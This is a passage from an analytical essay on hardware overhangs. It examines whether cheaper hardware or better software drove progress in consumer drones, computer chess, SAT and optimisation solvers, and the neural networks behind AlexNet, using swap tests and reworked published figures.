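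The dates support only part of this account. Apple's first phone with a gyroscope was the iPhone 4, in June 2010. By then Anderson had been writing about cheap gyroscopes for years, and the French company Parrot had announced its AR.Drone, a $299 quadcopter that people flew with a phone. The early money for these sensors came from other products. Car makers had been buying silicon accelerometers for airbags since the 1990s, camera makers used small gyroscopes to steady pictures, and Nintendo put motion sensors in its Wii controllers. Some hobbyists took the sensors out of Wii controllers and built drones around them, which is how a popular flight-control program, MultiWii, got its name.

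Phones probably did more for the drones of the following decade. They created huge demand for sensors, and for the processors, GPS chips, radios and small cameras that turned drones from hovering toys into flying cameras. Drone makers were a negligible part of that demand. If a government had banned drones from 2007 to 2013, the parts would have become cheap anyway, and builders could have started again with much better parts. Drones therefore pass the test of whether the hardware has other buyers more clearly than most technologies do.

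The United States had a partial restriction of this kind, which tightly limited commercial drone flights until 2016. But hobby flying stayed legal, so companies kept selling and improving drones. According to Stanford eCorner's *Flying Under the Radar* (2018), keeping clear of regulation was part of Anderson's strategy, along with low prices, large numbers of users and a tolerance for unreliable machines.

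### Was software the last step?

The rival explanation is that the parts were ready and drones were held back by a lack of software that ordinary people could afford and use. Some of Anderson's own figures support it. He thought the hardware for a good autopilot should cost no more than $300, including a healthy profit, and that the rest of the price was for intellectual property. If he was right, intellectual property accounted for at least $500 of the price of even an $800 autopilot.

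We can use Anderson's estimate to divide up the later fall in price. Going from $800 to $300 would have required only free software and more competition, and cheaper parts could then explain the drop from $300 to $129. On a log scale, the first step is 54% of the fall, or 77% if we start from a $5,000 autopilot. These shares are only as reliable as his guess of $300, which he made when he was about to start selling a cheaper product. Still, they suggest that cheaper components account for at most half of the fall in autopilot prices.

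Open-source software was part of the change. Volunteers wrote flight software, gave it away, and fixed one another's mistakes, so a new company no longer had to write its own. The Linux Foundation's *Dronecode Taking the Internet of Things to the Skies* describes phone parts and shared software as parts of the same development, which seems right.

But this research differed from the Wrights' because people already knew how to keep a quadcopter in the air. The basic control rule was decades old, university groups were already flying small quadcopters in the early 2000s, and MultiWii could run on a simple hobbyist processor. Programmers had to make known methods work with cheap, noisy sensors, then add features such as holding a position by GPS. Even if they had had the finished software in 1995, a drone would still have needed more expensive sensors and a heavier battery. Companies with the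 parts of 2013 but no open-source software could probably have built decent drones within a year or two, although they would have charged more.

### Sudden or gradual?

Drones spread over more than a decade. The Canadian company Draganfly was selling a small quadcopter to a few enthusiasts by about 2000. Parrot's cheaper model went on sale in 2010, and the Chinese company DJI released its $679 Phantom in 2013. In March of that year, Robohub put the number of drones from Anderson's DIY Drones at 40,000, compared with 7,500 that the military had deployed. Even in 2015, filming with the $750 Iris+ required about $730 of extra equipment, including the camera.

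A graph in Stanford eCorner's *How Quickly Fortunes Turn* (2018) makes the change look much more abrupt. Anderson uses the import price of helicopters in the United States to show when small drones disrupted the aerospace industry. If customs officials counted drones as helicopters, a surge in imports of cheap drones would lower the average price very quickly, even if no drone or helicopter had suddenly become cheaper. The graph would then measure how many drones people were buying rather than how fast the technology was improving.

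Someone watching component prices in 2005 could have predicted much of this. Small quadcopters already flew, so the main question was when ordinary buyers could afford them. At the pace of Moore's law, an autopilot that cost $800 in 2007 would cost $100 by 2013, close to the $129 that DIY Drones charged. The forecast would have been partly lucky, since free software seems to have accounted for about half the fall in price. It also would have been little help in predicting which companies would do well. Anderson's firm gave up making consumer drones after DJI overtook it.

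The same method would have failed for the aeroplane. A forecaster who watched only engine weight would have expected people to be flying by about 1893, but nobody then had a powered aircraft that a pilot could steer, whereas in 2005 there were already working quadcopters to price.

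## Computer chess: separating faster machines from better programs

Old chess programs still run, so people can do a real swap test on them and measure the result on a single scale, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points above another's, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only differences between ratings mean anything, and they are most reliable among players who share opponents. Chess programs now mostly play each other, so comparing two programs is safer than comparing a program with a human champion.

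A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean evaluating a million. A faster computer evaluates more positions in the same time, while a better program evaluates them more accurately or skips more of the pointless ones. An experimenter can therefore imitate a slow computer by giving a program less time on a fast one.

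### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,850. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips and searched about 200 million positions a second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022).

The LessWrong user hippke ran about 10,000 matches for *Measuring hardware overhang* to find out how much of that hardware a modern program would need. Stockfish 8, a leading program, played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. It rated about 3,400 on a modern computer and still rated about 3,000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common chip in 1997.

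hippke dated these results by converting the search speeds into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a measure of processor speed, and looking up when chips reached each level. Stockfish's rating dropped to Kasparov's at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100 MHz 486 chip, introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS, so hippke dated champion-level play on a desktop computer to that year.

MIPS are a rough guide to how fast a chip plays chess. One reader suspected that the conversion from MIPS underestimated old machines, because memory has improved less than processors have. The speeds that hippke quoted in reply suggest that it overestimated them. A modern Ryzen chip searches about 47 positions a second for each MIPS, and a Pentium 150 only about 20. (In the reply, hippke swapped the two ratios but drew the right conclusion.) So the Pentium was less than half as fast at chess as its MIPS figure implied,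 a difference that hippke considered equivalent to about 18 months of hardware progress.

The experiment also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any 486 computer had, though hippke thought this changed the date by less than a year. Even with these corrections, at 20 positions per MIPS, the 486 would search about 1,400 positions a second, less than a hundred-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

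### Counting positions instead

A year later hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time counting positions directly instead of using MIPS. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3,302 on a public rating list, running on an Athlon chip with 15 minutes for 40 moves. On that chip it searched 777,000 positions a second, or about 17.5 million in the 22.5 seconds available for an average move. hippke then played the program against a copy with half as much time, played that copy against one with half its time, and so on twelve times, adding up the rating points lost.

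| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Each row has a sixteenth of the compute of the row above. A cut of that size barely weakens a program that starts with plenty of compute, but severely weakens one that starts with little. How quickly the gains from extra compute shrink depends on the program. The gain from doubling the compute fell below 70 points at around a million positions per move for Stockfish 8, and at about four million for Houdini 3, a program from 2013.

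Finally, hippke collected measurements of how fast real chips run Stockfish. A 386 from 1989 searches 1,000 positions a second, a Pentium 75 from 1995 searches 6,200, and a Pentium III from 1999 searches 127,000. On the resulting chart, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, and the PC programs of the time reached it about nine years later, in about 2006. hippke considered this result more accurate than the 1994 estimate.

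However, the published figures imply that Kasparov's level was within reach of hardware from about 1993, not 1997. In 22.5 seconds the Pentium 75 would search about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating of nearly 2,980. Interpolating between the 386 and the Pentium gives the 1993 date, which is close to the first estimate. hippke warns that the match between speeds and years before 2000 could be wrong by "a factor of a few", and a factor of four equals three or four years of progress in chips. So the gap could be anywhere from about nine to thirteen years.

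Readers found other mistakes in the chart. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, so it was not the latest program, and a faulty script had put the later champion Magnus Carlsen's ratings in the wrong years. Neither mistake changes the estimated gap, but the program's date matters for explaining the gap.

### Old programs on new computers

The reverse test is harder because an old program may lose every game, which shows that it is worse but not by how much. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, lost its first thousand games against Stockfish.

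hippke therefore began with a smaller gap, between Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). Good desktop chips became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those years. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The two versions were 379 points apart on a public rating list and 631 apart in matches that the Stockfish team had run between its own versions, which tend to exaggerate differences. Dividing 189 by each of these, hippke concluded that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and better programs the rest.

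This probably overstates the share due to compute. The Stockfish team plays its versions against each other on equal hardware, so the 631 points measure only the improvement in the program. Adding the 189 points from faster chips gives a total of 820, of which compute supplied 23%. If the public list also compared the versions at equal speed, compute's share on that list is 189 out of 568 points, or 33%.

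Counting compute instead of rating points gives a similar result. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, so the improvement in the program was equivalent to five doublings of compute. Faster chips provided another three doublings, or 38% of the total of eight.

Before running the test, hippke predicted a split of 70% compute and 30% algorithms, but later agreed with a reader that the two figures were reversed. The prediction rested on gains over eight years of about 700 points from better programs and 375 from faster machines, which makes compute's share 35%. The corrected prediction agrees fairly well with the experiment, and better programs account for most of the progress.

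hippke later rented a large server and played Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13 in 1,911 games. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 points behind.

| | Pentium 90 (90,000 positions per move) | Modern PC (17.5 million positions per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 | About 3,120 (estimate) | 3,630 |

Rebel gained only 274 points from nearly 200 times as much compute. The new program on the new computer is 1,215 points stronger than the old program on the old computer, so compute seems to account for 23% of the improvement.

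But that figure depends on changing the computer first. In the table's estimate, the program changes first. hippke found that Stockfish 13 needed only about 20,000 positions per move to equal Rebel on a modern machine. If Stockfish 13 loses strength on slower machines in the same proportions as Stockfish 8 did, it would rate about 3,120 on the Pentium. Installing it there would gain about 700 points, and then replacing the Pentium would gain another 510, so compute's share would be 42%.

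Thompson and colleagues arrived at a very different figure. In their data on programs from 1957 to 2019, each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 points, and differences in compute explained 88% of the variation in strength. But programs and computers improved together, so much of the gain from better programs shows up in this kind of statistical comparison as an effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that computing power "implicitly" includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. In the swap test, where the program stayed the same, Rebel gained about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, half the regression estimate.

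### Adapting to bigger computers

The order matters because developers design a program for the computers they have. The AI researcher Paul Christiano prompted hippke's reverse tests with *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), in which he offered up to $10,000 for an answer. He separated three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers better. The first matters most for estimating what extra research could achieve on its own.

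Christiano proposed two matches to isolate the third source. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and we measure how little compute the new program needs to equal it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and we measure how much compute the old program needs to catch up. If the two compute ratios are the same, the new program is simply better. If the second ratio is much larger, a good part of the new program's advantage comes from its ability to use a big computer.

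For the two versions of Stockfish, the ratios are close. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about 27 times less compute, and Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times more to match Stockfish 13, although hippke played only ten games to establish the first figure. The eight years between them were apparently too short for adaptation to matter much.

Rebel and Stockfish 13 are about 25 years apart, and the ratio of compute they need to play equally well varies enormously with the level of play. On the steep part of Stockfish's curve, halving the compute lowers its rating by about 275 points, so Stockfish 13 should equal Rebel's original 2,415 with roughly 10,000 positions per move, a ninth of the compute Rebel used. When Rebel runs on a modern computer, Stockfish needs 1/800 as much compute to match it. Rebel would have to gain another 941 points to match Stockfish on a modern computer. Each doubling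 of compute so far has added about 36 points, so even if the gains stopped shrinking, Rebel would need 26 more doublings, or about 67 million times as much compute.

Stockfish 13 is roughly nine times, 800 times or 67 million times better than Rebel, depending on the level of play. Any percentage split between hardware and software therefore depends on where the comparison starts, and hippke agreed that "a fixed percentage is not a good answer".

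Modern programs store positions they have already examined in large tables in memory, and several readers thought old machines would have too little memory for these tables. hippke found that memory size changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points. A bigger concern is the small neural network that Stockfish has used to judge positions since version 12. One reader thought this version would not fit in a 1997 computer's memory. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a much larger network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old Pentium.

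### Swap tests on logic and planning problems

Chess might be unusual, but researchers have run similar tests on programs with more practical uses. A SAT solver takes a long logical formula and looks for true-or-false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. Chip designers use such solvers to check circuits for errors. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019, each on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

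| Average number of problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new computer alone solves 27 more problems and the new solvers alone solve 41 more, for a total of 68. Together they solve 138 more, so about half of the improvement appears only when both change. Hardware's share of the improvement is about 20% if we change the computer first and 70% if we change it last.

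Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Their results for individual solvers also suggest that solvers were adapted to the hardware of their time. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer (195) but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one.

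The choice of problems affects these numbers. The researchers wanted problems that were hard for new solvers but not hopeless for old ones. With an easier set, the new solvers would have finished nearly everything on the old computer too, and hardware would have looked unimportant.

Other solvers deal with planning. Linear programming finds, for example, the cheapest way to supply a set of shops from a set of warehouses. The mixed-integer version is harder because some answers must be whole numbers, since a company can't send half a lorry. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period. It found that computers had become about 20 times faster, and estimated that better algorithms had sped up linear programming another ninefold and the mixed-integer version about fiftyfold. On a log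 scale, hardware accounted for 58% of the total speedup in linear programming and 43% in the mixed-integer version.

Individual results vary widely around these averages, and Koch warned that the averages considerably understate progress in algorithms. Modern solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time. Nobody can calculate a speed-up for a problem the old program never solves, so the averages tend to leave out the problems on which the new design made the most difference.

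An older estimate covers a longer period. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold improvement in mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold improvement in hardware over nearly the same years. On a log scale, solvers and hardware contributed almost equally. The solver figure implies an improvement of about 76% a year, compared with about 23% a year in the later study. The difference may partly reflect a real slowdown and partly the choice of test problems.

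For many other kinds of problem, better algorithms have contributed much less. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson compared a wide range of algorithm families in 2021. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which tries to measure the same thing for language models, reports that 30–43% of those algorithms improved faster than hardware for inputs of a million items. In most cases, then, hardware improved at least as fast. Some families have little room left for improvement. A reader of hippke's first post pointed out that the obvious way for a computer to add two whole numbers is already nearly the best possible.

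The size of the problem matters for the same reason that Rebel fell so far behind. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to process n items, and a new one takes n × log₂ n. The new method is about 100 times faster with a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster with a million. People with bigger computers attempt bigger problems, so the same improvement in method becomes more valuable as hardware improves.

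### A ten-year gap without a ten-year jump

Computer chess ratings show no sudden leap, though we might expect one if programs could have played at champion level about ten years before they did. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, and no advance was worth ten years or more of earlier progress. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware.

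The top program on the Swedish list had 1,631 points in 1984, and programs reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so ratings rose by about 55 points a year. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have required a gain of about 550 points at once. On the public list, Stockfish gained 379 points between versions 3 and 13, an average of 38 points for each of ten numbered releases. Even the exaggerated figure from the team's own matches averages only 63 points per release.

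Steady progress of this kind is enough to produce the gap that hippke measured. Suppose better programs add s points a year and faster computers add h. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, about ten years after ordinary PC programs had reached Kasparov's level, so it had ten extra years of program development behind it, worth 10 × s points. Each year that we move it back to older hardware costs h points. It therefore falls to Kasparov's level after

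gap in years = 10 × s ÷ h

If programs and computers contribute equally, the gap is ten years. The measured range of nine to thirteen years would mean that programs contributed about as much as computers or slightly more. This is a simplification, since Stockfish loses points faster on slow machines, but it shows that the gap depends on how long we wait before doing the test. With the same steady progress, testing a program from 2026 would give a gap of twenty years, though nothing about 1997 would have changed.

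The largest advance in the Swedish record came in 2008 and was worth four years of progress. That year the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, just as a new version of Rybka took the lead. In a 2013 analysis quoted by AI Impacts, Katja Grace found large jumps on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, and concluded that both the faster computer and Rybka had contributed. Her finding contradicts hippke's view that the jump was peculiar to the Swedish list.

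Averaging can also hide jumps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a set of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which solver speed doubled every 13 months on fixed hardware. It attributes the smoothness partly to combining problems of very different difficulty. A new technique may suddenly make one group of problems solvable and do nothing for the rest. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* agrees that progress in these solvers came from decades of small improvements rather than any single technique. A chess rating also averages over thousands of games, so a program that suddenly learned to play one type of endgame perfectly would gain only a few points.

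A reader of Christiano's post argued that chess is a biased choice, because people can only track a field for decades if it improves slowly and steadily. The reader wrote that in other fields a single paper had cut the compute needed by twenty orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases in problems that anyone cared about at the time.

Go is a partial counterexample. Thompson and colleagues report that in 2006 a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, improved Go programs significantly. Two years later MoGo's developers adapted their program to the method and ran it on supercomputers, and the cost of the hardware behind the best Go programs rose sharply. Supercomputers had existed before, but only the new design made them worth using for Go. This is closer to a hardware overhang than anything in the chess record.

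### What could a forecaster have known?

A forecaster in 1997 could not test later programs, but could have run the programs of 1987 and 1997 on the same computer. This would have shown how fast software was improving, which together with the price trend for chips is enough to extend the rating curve. It would not have shown how much better programs could get on a 1994 machine.

The gain from extra hardware was also measurable in advance. When IBM's team planned Deep Blue, they expected about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed. A forecaster could have applied the same figure to PCs. Rebel, rated 2,415 on a Pentium 90, was 435 points below Kasparov, and closing that gap would take about 150 times the speed. Counting from December 1996, the date of the list that gives Rebel's rating, a PC would reach champion level in about 2007 if speed doubled every 18 months, or 2011 if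 it doubled every two years. PC programs reached that level in about 2006, a little earlier than forecast, as expected if the forecast leaves out improvements in software.

People who ignored both trends made worse predictions. When the top computers had just caught up with the top grandmasters, an analyst quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess* wrote that he saw no evidence computers would suddenly take over, because humans were improving just as fast. By July 2021 the best program's rating was 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest any human has reached.

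Even someone in 1994 who suspected a much better program was possible would have had trouble finding it. Stockfish's developers test code changes by playing thousands of very fast games. A thousand one-minute games take about 17 hours on a computer that searches 7.8 million positions a second, roughly the speed of a recent four-core chip. On a 486 searching 1,400 a second, the same games would take more than ten years.

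## Neural networks in 2012: old methods on cheap graphics chips

In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using two graphics cards made for video games and methods that mostly dated from the 1980s. Chess programs had improved along with ordinary computers, but neural networks needed a different kind of chip. The cost of hardware seems to have held them back, although the chips had been on sale for some years by then, and the data, training techniques and programming tools had also changed.

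### Learning from examples

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. Training sets the weights automatically, using examples such as pictures of digits labeled with the right answers.

Backpropagation is the method that adjusts the weights. After each example it calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It starts with the last layer and works backwards, using the results for one layer to calculate those for the layer before. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

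new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, the slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight drops by 0.002. Training repeats this for every weight, over millions of examples.

A convolutional network uses fewer weights by applying the same small detector, such as one for edges, everywhere in an image. A unit connected to every pixel of a 28 × 28 image needs 784 weights, but a 5 × 5 detector needs only 25.

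Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces backpropagation to 1963, noting that it was later reinvented twice, and convolutional networks to 1982. Backpropagation became popular after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, and Yann LeCun and his colleagues used it to train a convolutional network in 1989. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, banks were using LeCun's networks by the mid-1990s, and at one point the networks read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. The design worked on small, simple images but gave poor results on larger, more complex ones, and most of the field moved on to other methods.

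### Why game hardware suited them

An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions in order. A video game has to do much the same simple calculation for a huge number of pixels many times a second, so graphics chips have hundreds of small cores working side by side. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated separately, so this work can also be split among many small cores.

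Gamers paid for this hardware. Neural-network researchers were a negligible part of the market for graphics chips, as drone makers were of the market for motion sensors. But Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, now designs its most important chips mainly for AI.

Existing programs did not automatically run faster on graphics chips. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) give the example of multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, which took about 20 milliseconds. Only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic, and the rest was spent moving data to and from the card. To reduce the transfer time, they kept all the network's weights in the card's memory and sent it training images in large batches.

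### The same method on two kinds of chip

Raina and his colleagues then ran something close to a swap test. They used the same learning method to train deep belief networks, which have many layers and learn from unlabelled images, on a graphics card and on the same computer's dual-core processor. The card was 13 times faster for the smallest network and 73 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million weights. With the largest network, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor took almost 35 hours.

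The comparison seems fair to the ordinary processor, which ran highly optimised software. A second method, sparse coding, ran 5 to 15 times faster on the graphics card, but it needed a new algorithm designed to suit the card, so the speed-up didn't come from hardware alone. The experiment measured only speed, so it shows that researchers could now train much larger networks than the earlier ones listed in the paper, which had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, but not that larger networks would work well.

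A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), a group in Switzerland, tested that in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They asked whether the field's increasingly complicated methods were necessary, or whether plain networks just needed more training. They used ordinary backpropagation and no convolution on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their graphics card did the main calculations about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

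| Weights (millions) | Hidden layers | Test images misread | Training time on the card | Same training on an ordinary processor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3.3 | 3 | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 6.7 | 4 | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 12.1 | 5 | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
| 8.9 | 9 | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

The last column shows the card's time multiplied by 40. These figures are a little too high because the card sped up one part of the work only tenfold.

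The best previous error rate was 0.39%, from a more complex method. The new record meant four fewer errors in 10,000 images, which could easily be luck. It is more impressive that a plain network did as well as the complicated ones, since one with a single hidden layer had misread 0.70% in 2003. The following year Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, reached 0.31% by combining several such networks.

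Training methods, as well as hardware, had changed since the 1980s. The group slightly rotated, stretched and distorted the training images before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without this, a network with 12 million weights could have memorised the 60,000 pictures instead of learning what digits look like. But even the most elaborate of these distortions dated from 2003, so the experiment still comes close to changing only the hardware.

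Cireşan and colleagues say that processors in the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than those of 2010. At that speed, training their best network would have taken about ten years.

### Two graphics cards for six days

ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009, is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Its annual contest, which began in 2010, gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses.

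The 2012 winner is now known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the network had eight layers and 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers but only 60,000 weights.

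AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. This result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Five networks that used only the contest's images got 16.4%, and a single one got 18.2%. So averaging and extra data explain about three points of the eleven-point lead, and one network trained for less than a week would still have won by eight points.

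### Was it the data?

In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Earlier datasets mostly had tens of thousands of labelled images. Even with 1.2 million, AlexNet was prone to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely and doing badly on new ones. The team cropped and mirrored the images to produce 2,048 variants of each, and reported that without this they would have had to use much smaller networks. A faster chip would not have helped much without more training examples.

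On the other hand, a large dataset was not enough without a network that could use it. Everyone in the contest had the same images, but the winners in 2010 and 2011 used other methods and had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%, and the runner-up in 2012 did no better than the 2011 winner.

Building the dataset also had to wait for affordable labour. Li had planned to pay students to label the pictures, until she and a graduate student calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, had opened a couple of years earlier, and it cut the time to two years.

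### Were the techniques really old?

AlexNet differed from a 1989 network in design as well as in its number of weights. The team ranked the rectified linear unit as its most important new feature. This unit is simpler than the traditional kind: it outputs zero for any negative input and passes any other input on unchanged. In a test, a small network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with traditional units.

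We can compare this with the contribution of the graphics cards if we assume that each card was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, as in the digit experiment, and that the sixfold gain also applied to AlexNet.

| | New units | Traditional units |
|---|---|---|
| Two graphics cards | 5.5 days | 33 days |
| One ordinary processor | About 14 months | About 7 years |

On a log scale, hardware accounts for about 70% of the speed-up. The figures come from different networks and different cards, so the true share could be quite different. Understanding AI says the cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, which would make hardware's share larger, but both groups measured much smaller speed-ups for whole training runs.

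Other techniques improved accuracy rather than speed. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely too much on particular others. It reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps. The team had first described it in 2012, and it was practical partly because the cards were so fast. Two smaller changes, to how the network scaled and summarised its signals, together reduced the top-5 error by about 1.5 percentage points. AlexNet would have been far ahead of its competitors even without those two, but the team reported substantial overfitting without dropout. New design therefore mattered a good deal, though much of it served to make a very large network trainable, which hardly anyone had needed to do before.

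### Tools and believers

Until 2007, programmers could use a graphics chip for other work only by expressing the problem as drawing operations. A few researchers ran small neural networks this way from about 2005, but it was difficult and the speed-ups were modest. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let people program its chips in a language similar to C. Raina's and Cireşan's groups both used it.

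CUDA was probably necessary in practice, but it didn't create much demand by itself. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Nvidia had hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and its chief executive was not thinking about neural networks when the company created CUDA.

Most researchers were not thinking about neural networks. Krizhevsky and his colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Many people had also concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult.

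The digit experiment gives some idea of how much this neglect mattered. Cireşan's networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the card, and the same training would have taken about three days on an ordinary processor. Anyone with a desktop computer could therefore have found out that plain deep networks were trainable. But 1% was far from the record at the time, and approaching the record would have taken months more on the same computer, which helps explain why few people tried.

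### The hardware lottery

Hooker thinks hardware largely caused this neglect. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, which took a long time to succeed, are her main example of an idea that lost. Ordinary processors pass data to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which makes them slow at multiplying large grids of numbers. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed many processors working in parallel, and several groups built special machines and chips. None lasted, because demand was too low to cover the cost of custom chips. The popular programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, also suited rival methods based on logical rules much better.

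LeCun (2019) takes a similar view in *Deep Learning Hardware*, calling the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware" and noting that one early machine stored its weights in motor-driven dials.

Ordinary processors could train networks with many layers, but at a price that few researchers could pay. Hooker goes a little too far when she writes that it wasn't possible. LeCun's seven-layer network predates the use of graphics chips for this work, and the three-day estimate also counts against her claim. Hooker also reports that Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 for an image-recognition task that another group repeated a year later with two cores and four graphics chips. That group's paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), describes large clusters and graphics chips as two routes to the same goal.

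Lottery losers are also easy to find in hindsight, because we hear about the ideas that later succeeded. Plenty of ideas that run badly on today's chips are probably bad ideas. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Her modern example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for multiplying grids of numbers. Nobody knows whether it would be worth building a chip for it.

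Still, her argument exposes a weakness in the ten-times test. If Cireşan's best network would have taken ten years to train on a late-1990s processor, it would still have taken a year with ten times the hardware. A researcher who tried a somewhat faster computer would have seen a small improvement, and might reasonably have decided that neural networks needed better ideas. A lack of cheap hardware can look like a lack of research when the hardware needs to improve by a factor of several hundred.

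### How long was the surplus there?

| What AlexNet used | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Graphics chips that were practical to program | 2007 |
| A very large set of labelled images | 2009 |
| Rectified linear units | 2010 |
| Dropout | 2012 |

From 1989 until about 2007, neural networks for large images were held back mainly by a lack of cheap hardware, although the shortage of labelled images would have limited them too. After that, gamers' computers had suitable chips, but hardly anyone trained networks on them. This hardware overhang lasted five years at most, or two if we count from when the contest's images became available.

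Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had been growing 100-fold to 1,000-fold a decade. At that pace, the 40-fold gain from moving to a graphics card equalled five to eight years of hardware progress. The surplus was large for how recently it had appeared, because it came from switching to a different kind of chip rather than from years of gradual improvement.

However, graphics cards were less capable in 2007 than in 2012. Raina's card in 2009 had one gigabyte of memory, and AlexNet's two cards had three each, so a team in 2009 would have needed six cards to match AlexNet's total. Splitting a network across even two cards was awkward enough that the Toronto team let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

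The wait ended gradually, because several groups wrote fast programs for graphics cards and Li's group supplied the images, not because prices fell or a rule was lifted. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network with CUDA, and he told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. The digit record followed in 2010 and AlexNet in 2012. Someone who had read the papers on speed could have predicted much larger networks, but not how well they would recognise photographs.

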